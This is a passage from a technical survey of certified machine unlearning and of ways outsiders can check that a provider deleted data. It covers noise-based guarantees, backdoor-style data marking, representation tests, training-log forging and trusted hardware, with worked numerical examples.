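The noise is necessary because even a tiny difference from a retrained model can reveal that a record was in the training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear model in which each training example affects only one weight. Without that example in the training data, the weight is exactly zero. An unlearning method that leaves the weight at 0.001 nearly matches retraining, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was used.

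Suppose a proof limits the distance to 0.01, and the provider wants ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The classical formula for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise gives the standard deviation σ of the noise on each weight:

σ = distance × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε = 0.01 × √(2 × 11.74) ≈ 0.048.

The formula gives slightly more noise than necessary, and an exact calculation brings σ down to about 0.037. Noise of 0.048 also protects better than ε = 1 guarantees. Along the direction in which the two models differ, it produces two bell curves with centres 0.21 standard deviations apart, so no attack can have a balanced accuracy above 54%, compared with the 73% that ε = 1 alone permits.

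Nobody knows in advance which direction the models will differ in, so the noise has to cover every direction. In a network with 11 million weights, noise of 0.048 per weight has a total length of about 160, which is 16,000 times the difference it hides. A useful guarantee therefore needs a very small distance between the models, a small number of weights, or a model that can recover from the noise.

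### One Newton step for linear models

Guo and colleagues study linear classifiers such as logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights. The training loss of such a model is convex and has exactly one minimum. Unlearning a record means moving from the minimum for all the data to the minimum for the retain set. At the old minimum, the slopes that the individual examples contribute to the loss cancel out. Removing an example upsets this balance, and a *Newton step* uses the curvature of the loss to estimate where the new minimum lies:

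new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ.

Here Δ is the slope that the removed example contributed, and H is the curvature (the Hessian matrix) of the loss on the retain set.

For example, if a model has a single weight that minimises the total squared distance to the numbers 1, 2 and 9, the best weight is their average, 4. To remove the 9, the algorithm computes Δ = 2 × (4 − 9) = −10 and H = 2 + 2 = 4. The new weight is 4 − 10/4 = 1.5, which is exactly the average of 1 and 2.

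The step is exact here because a squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. For logistic regression the curvature varies, so the step ends near the minimum and leaves a small slope that could reveal information about the removed record. Guo and colleagues prove that this slope is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. They also give a bound that can be calculated from the actual data and is several orders of magnitude smaller.

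The provider hides the leftover slope by adding a random slope to the loss when first training the model. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the random slope's standard deviation must be about 4.4 times the limit on the leftover slope. Each deletion raises that limit, so the random slope can cover only a limited number of deletions before the provider has to retrain.

In a test on a million photographs of scenes, preparing a linear classifier for more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 reduced its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. One removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training the classifier. The classifier sits on top of a large image network that other people had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything that network learned. Someone whose photograph was in both collections would still influence the combined model after the photograph was removed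 from the classifier.

Unusual records use up more of the budget. When Guo and colleagues sorted handwritten digits by the size of the Newton step needed to remove them, oddly shaped digits needed the largest steps and typical ones the smallest. Two later results are consistent with this. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) proves that unlearning is an easy optimisation problem if the unlearned model still predicts the removed data well. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to each record, so that typical records need less. When the training itself is noisy, however, its guarantee is complete only for ridge regression, another linear method, and the paper leaves deep networks as an open problem.

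### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

The loss of a neural network has many minima, and removing one record could in principle send training towards a different one. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, by Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, avoids the problem by limiting the distance by force. The method has four steps:

1. Shrink the original model's weights, if necessary, so that their total length is at most C₀.
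2. Take a training step on the retain set, with the gradient cut to a maximum length and with weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every weight, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise is sufficient for the chosen ε and δ.
4. Fine-tune on the retain set without noise. This cannot weaken the guarantee, because it doesn't use the forget set.

This works because the procedure shrinks the gap between a run that starts from the original model and one that starts from a retrained model. In one of the paper's settings, C₀ is 20, so the gap is at most 40 at the start. Each step halves the gap through weight decay, and the limited gradients can then widen it by at most 0.2. After 11 steps the gap is at most 0.42. Hiding a gap of 40 all at once would take noise of about 194 per weight, while this setting uses 0.26 at each step.

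The proof makes no assumptions about the loss, which is unusual for neural networks. The model-clipping variant limits the weights instead of the gradient, and each of its noisy steps multiplies δ by a factor below 1. If ε = 1 and the standard deviation of the noise on each weight equals the limit on the norm of the whole weight vector, the factor is about 0.51, so 18 steps bring δ below 0.00001.

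Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1 and a network of only 20,000 weights. The main version reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50% accuracy after 23 passes, compared with 30. They also tested a larger network that had learned its features from public images, and applied unlearning only to the last few layers. The advantage was then small. On a dataset with 100 classes, the method took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy and retraining took 34.

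They take the quick recovery as a sign that the method preserves useful information from the original model. That is hard to reconcile with the guarantee, because in the 11-step setting weight decay halves the original weights 11 times along with the gap, leaving them at 1/2,048 of their original size under the noise.

Dolgova and Stich (2026) generalize this argument in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*. The proof covers any two starting points within the limit, including random weights. If the procedure misses a target accuracy 5% of the time when it starts from the trained model, then with ε = 1 it misses at most about 14% of the time when it starts from random weights. Starting from random weights and using only the retain set is retraining. Any large speedup would therefore also be available to someone who had never trained the original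 model, and the procedure would be a faster way to retrain.

The problem is more visible in larger models. Dolgova and Stich applied the method to a small vision transformer that was 88% accurate on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They propose adding noise to one block of weights at a time, and basing the amount on an estimate of how far apart the original and retrained models are instead of on the worst case. When they used this version to remove one of the ten classes, unlearning took less than a minute and the resulting model was 83.4% accurate on test images. Retraining took 46 minutes and gave 86.1% accuracy.

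The second change makes the guarantee conditional on the estimate, as Dolgova and Stich acknowledge. They measured the distance in ten pairs of training runs. If all ten distances are below some value, one can be 95% confident only that at most 26% of further pairs would exceed it. When a pair does exceed it, the stated ε no longer holds, so the probability of this happening must be included in δ, and ten pairs are far too few to support a δ of 0.00001.

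### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) keeps more of the original training. The provider trains for T steps, saves a checkpoint K steps before the end, and adds noise to the final model. To delete data, the provider returns to the checkpoint, trains for K steps on the retain set, and adds noise again. If K equals T, this is ordinary retraining.

The distance follows from assuming that no example's gradient is longer than G and that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Suppose m of the n records are in the forget set. Before the checkpoint, each step of size η can multiply the gap between the original path and the retraining path by up to 1 + ηL and add at most 2ηGm/n to it. After the rewind, both paths use the same data, so each step can still multiply the gap by up to 1 + ηL but adds nothing further.

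This growth is exponential in the number of steps. Mu and Klabjan estimate L at 0.2065 and G at 0.5946 for a network that predicts the length of hospital stays, and use a step size of 0.01. The table applies their formula to these values, with 1% of the data to forget, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001:

| Share of training repeated after the rewind | Noise per weight, 78 training steps | Noise per weight, 3,600 training steps |
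|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.045 | 501 |
| 50% | 0.026 | 475 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 249 |

The hospital model trained for 78 passes in batches of 2,048 records, or about 3,600 steps. The proof doesn't strictly apply to this model, because the proof requires every step to use the whole dataset. Mu and Klabjan use a fixed noise of 0.01 in most of their comparisons. With that noise, their face classifier had an AUC of 0.95 on test images, compared with 0.98 for a retrained model without noise. Repeating 19% of the training took 0.9 hours, while the original training took 4.6 hours.

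They got reasonably accurate models only at very high values of ε, as they did with the other certified methods they tested. They describe ε in this range as a relative setting without a specific theoretical meaning.

### When the assumptions fail or ε is large

The guarantee is proved under conditions that involve L and G. Mu and Klabjan cannot calculate these for a real network, so they estimate them. They set G to the largest gradient they saw during training, averaged over batches, and L to the largest value from 100 slightly altered copies of the final model. The largest value in a sample can be well below the true maximum, which would make the noise too small. The formula for L in their appendix also divides the distance by the change in gradient, when it should divide the change in gradient by the distance. If their code does the same, the estimate of L is wrong, and the noise depends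 exponentially on L.

Conditions can fail for linear models too. Some proofs assume fixed lower and upper bounds on the curvature of each example's loss. Pandey and colleagues show that the two bounds cannot both hold for ridge regression when the model has about as many parameters as examples. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that guarantees based on Newton steps weaken when the forget set is not a random sample, because the retain set then differs systematically from the original data. Real requests are unlikely to be a random sample. Even if every condition holds, a bug can break the guarantee, as one did in the code that Tramèr and colleagues audited.

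Even when all its assumptions hold, a guarantee with a large ε permits almost any attack. With ε = 10 and δ = 0, it allows an attack to recognise more than 99.99% of unlearned models while wrongly flagging only about one retrained model in 22,000. The two kinds of model may be much harder to tell apart than that, but the proof doesn't establish it.

### Many deletions

Retraining and SISA stay exact however many records people delete. Noisy fine-tuning with the fixed limit C₀ needs no more noise for a large forget set than for a small one, because its proof covers any two starting points within the limit. The guarantees for rewind-to-delete and Newton steps weaken as people delete more data. In rewind-to-delete, the required noise is roughly proportional to the number of deleted records. With Newton steps, the leftover slopes add up if the provider removes records one at a time. If the provider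 removes them in a single batch, the worst-case limit on the leftover slope grows with the square of their number, so the limit for a batch of ten is about 100 times the limit for one record, rather than ten times. Pandey and colleagues prove that one noisy Newton step keeps the model accurate as long as the number of deletions grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of examples, which is about 32 for a million examples.

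One person may have many records, which weakens the guarantee from differentially private training. If that guarantee is (ε, δ) for one image, the standard guarantee for k images is (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 per image, a patient with 100 X-rays gets an ε of 10 and a δ of about 22, which guarantees nothing because δ is a probability and cannot meaningfully exceed 1.

### Requests that depend on earlier models

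*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who sees none of their personal information in a new language model and leaves their data in. A few weeks later, after the provider has processed other people's deletions, the model starts to reproduce the user's information, and the user asks for deletion too. This request is *adaptive*, meaning that it depends on earlier outputs of the system, and many guarantees assume that no request is adaptive.

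SISA's guarantee can fail when deletion requests are adaptive, meaning that they depend on the published models. Suppose people can work out from the published sub-models which shard holds their records, and everyone in the first shard asks to leave, so that the shard is now empty. Retraining from scratch would have spread the remaining records at random over all the shards, and an empty one would be extremely unlikely. The distributions produced by unlearning and by retraining are therefore easy to tell apart, even though the provider followed the procedure exactly. Cianfarani and Cohen credit *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* with showing this failure. Its fix uses differential privacy to hide the random assignment of records to shards.

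*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) argues that even perfect retraining can fail. In its example, the model is the sum of the numbers in a dataset. One dataset contains −2, −1 and 2, and the other contains −2, 1 and 2. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion; otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The first sum is −1, so −2 and −1 are deleted and the new sum is 2. The second sum is 1, so 1 and 2 are deleted and the new sum is −2. Someone who knows how people react but sees only the new sum can tell whether the deleted records included −1 or 1.

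Unlearning removed the deleted number from the new sum, but information about it survives in other people's decisions to leave or stay. The example therefore doesn't refute any theorem about closeness to retraining, but it does break a promise that later models would reveal nothing about a deleted record. Chourasia and Shah propose protecting the people who stay as well. They prove that a deletion guarantee for non-adaptive requests extends to adaptive ones if the published models are also differentially private for the records still in the dataset.

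They also warn that an algorithm can meet the usual definition for each model it releases while keeping internal data that still depend on deleted records, and that these data can leak out over many later releases. Rewind-to-delete, for example, keeps a checkpoint from training on all the original data, including records the provider has since deleted, and its guarantee covers the published model but not this checkpoint.

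### Comparing the old model with the new one

The guarantees for a single model assume that an attacker sees only the unlearned model, but anyone who kept the earlier version can compare the two. In the example of the three numbers, the model's weight was 4 before the deletion and 1.5 afterwards. Although the second model was a perfect retraining, an observer who knows that the count went from three to two can calculate the deleted number as 3 × 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 9.

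The method of Guo and colleagues has the same weakness, despite its noise. They draw the random slope once, before the first training run, so it affects both models in the same way. The difference between the old and new weights is exactly H⁻¹Δ. An observer who can estimate the curvature H from similar data can therefore recover Δ. For logistic regression, Δ is a known penalty term plus a multiple of the deleted person's features.

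Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2021) and by Bertran and colleagues (2024) that uses such differences to detect or reconstruct deleted records. Mu and Klabjan tried a comparison attack on their face classifier after removing all photographs of some of the celebrities. On a fully retrained model without noise, an attack using only the new model had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing, while an attack using both the old and new models had an AUC of 0.81. Mu and Klabjan point out that part of this may come from differences between the deleted celebrities and the outsiders used for comparison, so the figure may overstate what the deletion revealed.

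Chourasia and Shah exclude these attacks from their definition, because the attacker relies on a model that the provider published before the request. That may be a reasonable reading of the law, which can hardly oblige a provider to undo what others have already downloaded. The patient in the hospital example is still at risk, because any customer that kept last year's version can compare it with the new one. The patient's record was one of many in the training set before the request, but afterwards it may be the only thing that distinguishes the two models. Noise can prevent this only if the provider adds it independently to both versions, so the provider has to plan for deletion before the first release.

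### Copies in the retain set

Every guarantee in this section takes the division into forget set and retain set as given. If a patient's X-ray is in the forget set but a second copy remains in the retain set, a retrained model still learns from that copy. An unlearned model can then match the retrained one exactly (ε = δ = 0), and an attack on the X-ray can still succeed every time.

Exact copies of an image are fairly easy to find. Cropped versions in teaching collections, follow-up scans under different patient numbers, and reports that describe the image in other words are harder. Text is harder still, because a paraphrase can preserve a private fact without sharing any phrase with the original. Stronger noise would not help, because it only hides differences between the unlearned and the retrained model, and both learn from any copy that was missed. Someone has to search the data and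 decide what counts as the same information before the unlearning algorithm starts, and no theorem about the algorithm can show that the search was complete.

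## Checking a provider from outside

A data owner who doesn't trust the provider can often only send inputs to the model and read the answers. As the hospital found, the answers about one ordinary record reveal little. Some researchers therefore have users plant something in their data that is easier to detect.

### Marking data before training

Sommer, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Athena*, adapt the *backdoor*, an attack that hides a pattern in the training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. In Athena, users do this to their own data:

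1. Before uploading anything, the user picks a private trigger, such as four pixels with a fixed value, and a random target label.
2. The user adds the trigger to some of their examples, changes the labels of those examples to the target label, and uploads everything.
3. Once the model is in service, the user adds the trigger to new examples and counts the *hits*, meaning answers with the target label. This gives an estimate of the hit rate while the data are in the model. Trying a different, unused trigger gives an estimate of the hit rate in a model that never trained on the trigger.
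4. The user asks the provider to delete their data.
5. The user sends a fresh set of examples with the trigger and counts the hits again. Too many hits mean that the provider kept the data.

The null hypothesis is that the provider deleted the data. A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis only on strong evidence, so this choice protects honest providers from false accusations. The test assumes that the provider can't tell who is asking, so users need an anonymous channel.

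Sommer and colleagues tried this on six datasets, with 5% of users marking half of their examples. Each test used 30 queries and allowed one false accusation per 1,000 honest providers. The miss rate is the chance that a provider that kept the data passes. These are the results for four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Hit rate if deleted | Hit rate if kept | Miss rate, assuming average hit rates | Miss rate for a single user |
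|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (digits, 10 classes) | 11.0% | 95.6% | 3 × 10⁻²² | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 7.8% | 95.7% | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3.8% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 0.08% | 93.9% | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.04% |
| AG News (news texts, 4 classes) | 26.5% | 95.6% | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 8.1% |

The last two columns differ greatly because the first of them is calculated as if every user's trigger worked at the average rate. Real triggers vary, and sending more queries doesn't improve a poor one. Pooling the results of several users helps much more. With three users, the miss rate was 0.04% on AG News and below 0.001% on the other three datasets.

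A trigger can also lead a user to accuse an honest provider. Sommer and colleagues found a few users whose triggers scored many hits in a model that had never been trained on their data, probably because another user had a similar trigger and the same target label. Trying an unused trigger in step 3 wouldn't reveal the problem, since the clash affects only the user's own trigger. The user would have to test that trigger on the model before uploading any data, and even then someone with a similar trigger could join later.

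### A test with 30 queries

Suppose a model has ten classes, and the trigger's hit rate is 10% if the provider deleted the data and 50% if not. The second rate is well below those in the table, but it is close to the 48% that Sommer and colleagues measured when a single user marked only 50 images of digits. The user sends 30 queries and accuses the provider if there are 10 hits or more. The binomial distribution gives

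Pr[10 or more hits, if deleted] = 0.045%

Pr[10 or more hits, if kept] = 97.9%.

The test wrongly flags about one honest provider in 2,200 and catches about 98% of providers that did not delete the data. A threshold of nine hits would catch 99.2% but wrongly flag about one honest provider in 500. The formula printed in the Athena paper gives a threshold of nine in this example, even if the user allows only one honest provider in 1,000 to be wrongly flagged. The error rates in the paper's tables match the correct rule, so the error seems to be only in the printed formula.

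The calculation assumes both hit rates are known, but the user has to estimate them. Three hits in 30 queries give an estimate of 10%, but the 97.5% Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 26.5%, which is also the rate for AG News. At that rate, a user with a threshold of 10 would falsely accuse about a quarter of honest providers. Sommer and colleagues show that the stated confidence remains valid if the user replaces both estimates with cautious limits. The user then needs more queries to reach the same confidence.

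The hit rate for data that the provider kept can also change between the estimate and the test. Training on new data can overwrite a trigger, so if a trigger disappears after a year, the deletion request may not be the reason. Sommer and colleagues recommend testing soon after the request.

Partial deletion is harder to detect than no deletion. When the researchers left 70% of the marked examples out of training, the hit rate fell to 25%, and a test of thirty queries failed to detect the remaining examples about 80% of the time.

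### What a pass supports

If the user initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the marked data are still in the model, getting fewer than 10 hits lowers that chance to about 2%. The hospital's attack on an ordinary record lowered it only to one third.

That conclusion applies only to the marked examples. Retraining without any of the user's data removes the influence of marked and unmarked examples together, but approximate unlearning doesn't guarantee this. In *SMS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied an approximate method to a model trained on handwritten digits. Accuracy fell much faster on the marked examples than on the genuine examples the user wanted removed. A model can therefore stop responding to a trigger while the genuine data still influence it.

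The conclusion also applies only to the model that answered the queries. The provider may still have the records in storage, in an older version of the model or in another product.

Sommer and colleagues suggest that a regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission could recruit users to plant marked data and then ask for its deletion. This would show how a provider handled those requests, but applying the result to a patient's request means assuming that the provider treats all requests alike. A hospital could hardly plant the marks itself, because Athena relies on false labels, which would be wrong diagnoses in a set of chest X-rays.

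A provider that protects individual records well is harder for an individual to check. Training with differential privacy weakens any one user's trigger. In a test on digits with ε = 2, 30 users had to work together to get a hit rate of 52% and a miss rate of 1%.

### Later schemes

Marking the data is worth the effort because unmarked data give a weak signal. Sommer and colleagues ran the same test with a membership inference attack on 30 unmarked examples. When they allowed one false accusation per 1,000 honest providers, the test missed between 72% and 99.8% of the providers that had kept the data.

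Several later schemes try to get a strong signal without false labels or without planning ahead. *EVE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lets the user wait until the deletion request. SMS puts the mark into genuine examples. *Really Unlearned?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes IndirectVerify, which alters some training images to change the model's answer on a different image. TruVRF, which Zhou and colleagues compare with their own method, examines the gradients that the forgotten data produce in the model.

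| Scheme | When the user has to act | Access needed | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVE | At the deletion request | The model's answers, its gradients or an approximation of them, and an agreed unlearning algorithm | After unlearning, 100% of the chosen test images changed class |
| SMS | Before training | The model's reconstructions of its inputs, and a provider that trains it to produce them | Mark found in 95–100% of examples before retraining and 0–2% after |
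| IndirectVerify | Before training | The model's answers and knowledge of its architecture | A yes-or-no answer from one image, with hypothesis testing left to later work |
| TruVRF | After the deletion request | The weights and gradients of the models before and after unlearning | Accepted 88–95% of properly retrained models |

In EVE, the user slightly alters the data they submit for deletion. Unlearning the altered data with the agreed algorithm also makes the model misclassify test images that it used to classify correctly. The user takes these errors as a sign that the provider ran the algorithm. EVE's null hypothesis is that the provider did not unlearn, the reverse of Athena's, so the user needs positive evidence of unlearning.

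The statistical rule in EVE is too lenient when every answer is wrong, because two wrong answers out of two satisfy it at any confidence level. For a model with ten classes, the null hypothesis allows an error rate of up to 90%, so reaching 95% confidence would take 29 wrong answers in a row.

A more basic problem is that EVE would fail an honest provider that retrains from scratch. Retraining never uses the altered data, so the new model would still classify the test images correctly. The paper therefore limits EVE to approximate unlearning, but even there, EVE tests for a difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one.

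SMS avoids this difficulty. The user blends a personal pattern, called a seed, into genuine examples without changing their labels. The provider trains the model to reconstruct its inputs as well as classify them, and the user checks whether the seed appears in the reconstructions. Training this way was about 40% slower than ordinary training. The seed also has to be fairly visible. On CIFAR-10, the user's check found 98% of seeds at full strength but only 66% at one fifth of that strength.

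A model that can no longer reproduce a small pattern in the corner of an image may still retain other information about that image. The SMS paper argues that once this pattern, the seed, is gone, the rest of the example must be gone too, but its proof shows only that reconstructing an image takes far more information than naming its class.

### Looking inside the model

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and work by Zhou and colleagues show that a provider can pass output tests, and checks that replay its reported training steps, without forgetting the data. Passing therefore makes an oversight less likely but can't rule out deceit, though failing is still strong evidence against the provider.

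Zhou and colleagues conclude that a verifier should examine a model's *representations*, the numbers that a network computes for an input on the way to its answer. Their method, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), compares the original model with the unlearned one:

1. Run the forgotten examples and an equal number of retained examples, the controls, through both models. If the request concerns individual examples, choose controls from the same classes.
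2. Measure how much each example's representation changed in four respects: which units respond most strongly, the overall direction of the numbers, which reference examples are closest, and how well the example still fits in with others of its class.
3. For each measure, subtract the controls' average change from that of the forgotten examples.
4. Shuffle the labels "forgotten" and "control" at random 1,000 times and repeat the subtraction each time.
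5. Express each of the four real differences relative to its variation under shuffling, and take the second largest. Accept the unlearning if this value is above the level that shuffling exceeds only 5% of the time.

Shuffling the labels shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. Suppose one measure gives changes of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for three forgotten examples and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 for three controls. The averages differ by 0.5. There are 20 ways to label three of the six examples "forgotten", and only the true one gives a difference that large, so chance would produce it 5% of the time. The test uses the second-largest difference among the four measures, so a large result requires a large difference on at least two of them.

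The controls are needed because almost any further training changes the representations of all examples. In one set of experiments, omitting the controls lowered the share of correct decisions from 99% to 84% for requests to remove a whole class, and from 96% to 77% for requests to remove individual examples.

RUV's null hypothesis is that the forgotten examples changed no more than the controls. Its 5% limit is therefore on the chance of wrongly accepting a provider that did nothing specific to the forgotten data, whereas Athena's limit of one in 1,000 is on the chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider.

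The verifier needs much more access than an ordinary user has. It must run both models in software that exposes the representations, and it needs the forgotten data, the controls and a reference set of up to 10,000 examples. It doesn't need the weights, the gradients or the training logs. A regulator might obtain all this, but a patient could not, if only because the controls are other people's records. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the software reports the representations truthfully and leave open whether the model tested is the one in service.

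RUV's reported accuracy is the share of real unlearning runs that it accepted. Averaged over three image datasets and six methods, including retraining and SISA, this was 98.9% for class requests and 94.9% for requests covering individual examples. So RUV rejected about 1% of class runs and 5% of individual-example runs even though the provider had done what the user asked. For individual examples, it rejected 4% of full retrainings.

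RUV also rejected more than 99% of the submissions that only imitated forgetting, while three output tests rejected 5% or less on average. But these submissions left the representations unchanged, and RUV tests for changed representations, so it was almost certain to reject them. Zhou and colleagues argue that faking the internal changes would take a provider at least as much work as unlearning. Their argument covers only one way of faking them, and the experiments don't include a provider that tries to fool RUV itself.

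### Do changed representations mean forgotten data?

RUV measures how far the model has moved from the original. This doesn't establish forgetting, defined at the start as closeness to a retrained model, because a model can move far from the original without getting closer to a retrained one.

In one of the paper's control experiments, the researchers gave models extra training on the examples they were supposed to forget, after which the models classified more than 99% of those examples correctly. RUV still accepted 3% of these models for class requests and 7% for individual examples. These error rates are low, but RUV certified forgetting for each accepted model even though it had been trained further on the data.

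RUV accepts incomplete forgetting much more often. When the researchers carried out only three quarters of a request, it accepted 84% of the models for requests to forget a class and 65% for requests to forget individual examples.

The accuracy figures also count every run of an approximate method as real unlearning, however much it failed to remove. RUV accepted about 95% of the runs in which Scrub was used to remove individual examples, yet Naderloui and colleagues could recognise some vulnerable images after unlearning with Scrub. The two experiments used different settings, but both results can easily be true. RUV would then detect that an unlearning method had run on the right data, which is useful to know about a provider that might have done nothing, but it would not measure how much the method had removed.

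An honest provider can fail the check for the opposite reason. If a patient's X-ray closely resembles many others, a retrained model may represent it almost exactly as the original did, because it learned the same things from the other images, and there is little change to detect. The experiments may also have made detection easier by starting the retrained models from the same initial weights as the originals. Retraining from new random weights would change how the model represents every example, including the controls, and might make the extra change specific to the forgotten data harder to see.

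The small size of the hospital's request is another obstacle. In the main experiments, a request to forget individual examples covered 10% of the training data, or 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. With one forgotten X-ray and one control, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so even the most extreme result would occur half the time by chance. A patient with a single record could therefore never get a result significant at the 5% level, whatever the provider did.

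## Proving that the unlearning procedure was carried out

Training with a record and training without it can produce exactly the same weights, so no test of a finished model can fully settle whether a provider deleted the record. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) concluded that outsiders therefore have to check the unlearning process instead.

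### The same weights from different data

Suppose a model has a single weight, and each training step moves it a tenth of the way to the average of a batch of two numbers. If the weight starts at 0, the batch {1, 3} moves it to 0.2, and so does the batch {2, 2}. When the person who supplied the 3 asks for its deletion, the provider can leave the model unchanged and claim to have trained it on {2, 2}. Nobody can disprove this from the weight, because both batches produce the same value.

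Some definitions count a model as unlearned if its weights could have come from training on the retain set. By such a definition, this model has forgotten the 3 even though it was never changed. Thudi and colleagues therefore argue that the only claim outsiders can audit is that the provider ran a particular algorithm designed for inspection.

The 3 still influences the weight after the swap. The provider picked {2, 2} because its average matches that of {1, 3}. If the person had supplied a 5, the provider would have picked {3, 3}, and the weight would be 0.3.

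Thudi and colleagues also write that their argument invalidates all existing approximate approaches to unlearning, but it does not invalidate (ε, δ)-unlearning, which compares the distributions of models that two procedures produce. A provider that always returns the old network fails that comparison, because actually retraining with random batches would almost never produce the same weights.

### Why a training log is not enough

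A provider could hand over a log of its retraining, with the batch and settings used in each step and the weights after it. The verifier reruns each step and accepts it if the result is close enough to the next weights in the log. Some tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers, and different hardware adds them in different orders.

Jia and colleagues had proposed such logs, which they called *proof-of-learning*, to show who trained a model. A thief who steals a finished model would have to invent the entire log, but a provider faking a deletion already has a genuine log and only needs to replace the batches that contained the deleted record. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

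Forging provably gets easier as batches grow. The average gradient of a batch of b examples differs from the overall average by more than ε with probability at most σ²/(bε²), where σ² measures how much the gradients vary between examples. Two large batches therefore tend to produce nearly the same step.

They also tried it on a small network trained on handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one that came closest to reproducing the step. With batches of 1,000 images, the error in the weights was about 0.000001. When they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error was still below 0.0001.

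Whether a forging error of 0.000001 is small depends on how far a single image moves the weights. At the learning rate in this experiment, one image in a batch of 1,000 moves them by 0.00001 times the length of its gradient. The error is therefore a tenth of the image's effect on the step if that length is 1, and ten times the effect if it is 0.01.

Forging does not always take less computation than retraining either. With 60 batches in each pass through the data, a forger who tries 60 candidate replacements for the one batch that contained the image computes as many gradients as full retraining would. On a dataset a thousand times larger, with the same batch size, that search would take a thousandth of the computation of retraining.

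*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors from forging with the rounding differences between honest reruns. The forging errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who allows only for ordinary rounding would catch the existing attacks. A verifier with the original hardware and software can demand an exact match, which Baluta and colleagues proved those attacks cannot achieve.

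A better attack might still find a different batch with exactly the same gradient, as in the example with {1, 3} and {2, 2}. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues write this search as a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but the forger needs one that consists of valid images, each with pixel values between 0 and 255 and a single label. They conjecture that finding such a solution may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression.

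*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) calculates how rare suitable replacements are. Under the paper's assumptions, the set of data points whose gradients lie within ε of a target has a volume at most proportional to ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d = 10 and r = 2, a tolerance ten times stricter makes this limit 10,000 times smaller. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would have to use very unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. This result is less reassuring if the dataset already contains near-copies of the deleted record, because a forger can look for those.

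Comparing errors with rounding also catches only a forger who keeps the old weights and rewrites the log. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes another attack, in which the provider retrains on the retain set but picks batches whose gradients resemble those of the deleted data. Every step in the new log is genuine. The attack saves no computation, so it would appeal mainly to a provider that wants to keep what the model learned from the deleted data.

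### Running the procedure in trusted hardware

In *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022), the provider trains and runs the model inside an *enclave*, a protected area of a processor that shields programs from the rest of the machine. The enclave signs a statement of which program ran on which data. The signing key never leaves the enclave, so the provider cannot sign a false statement itself.

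Their protocol uses SISA, the sharded form of retraining, and covers three claims:

- The original model really did learn from the record.
- The provider retrained the affected sub-models without the record.
- New predictions come from the retrained model.

A provider could delete the record from one copy of the model and keep answering customers with another. To guard against this, the enclave signs each prediction together with a fingerprint of the model that made it. Users can't practically check every signature, so Weng and colleagues add another enclave that monitors the predictions and reports any that come from the wrong model.

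The enclaves in common use had only about 94 megabytes of memory for applications, so Weng and colleagues keep the data and sub-models outside and store a compact list of fingerprints inside, which the enclave uses to detect tampering. They tested the system with a small network on a shard of 56,073 records, one of five in a shopping dataset. The system needed about 3 megabytes of additional storage. The network was 95% accurate before the deletion, and its accuracy changed little afterwards. These enclaves run on ordinary processors. Weng and colleagues have not yet extended the system to the faster chips that large models need, which they leave to future work.

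The guarantee depends on secure hardware and bug-free programs. Weng and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which extract secrets by observing how a processor behaves, and they cite attacks that have stolen keys from this type of enclave. Anyone with such a key could sign a false statement that data had been deleted.

### A cryptographic proof, step by step

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) uses two standard cryptographic tools instead of special hardware. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of some data, and finding other data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. A provider that publishes a hash therefore commits to the data without revealing them. A *SNARK* is a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, and it can keep some of the inputs secret.

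The protocol works as follows:

1. The provider and the users agree on the functions for setting up the model, training it and unlearning records.
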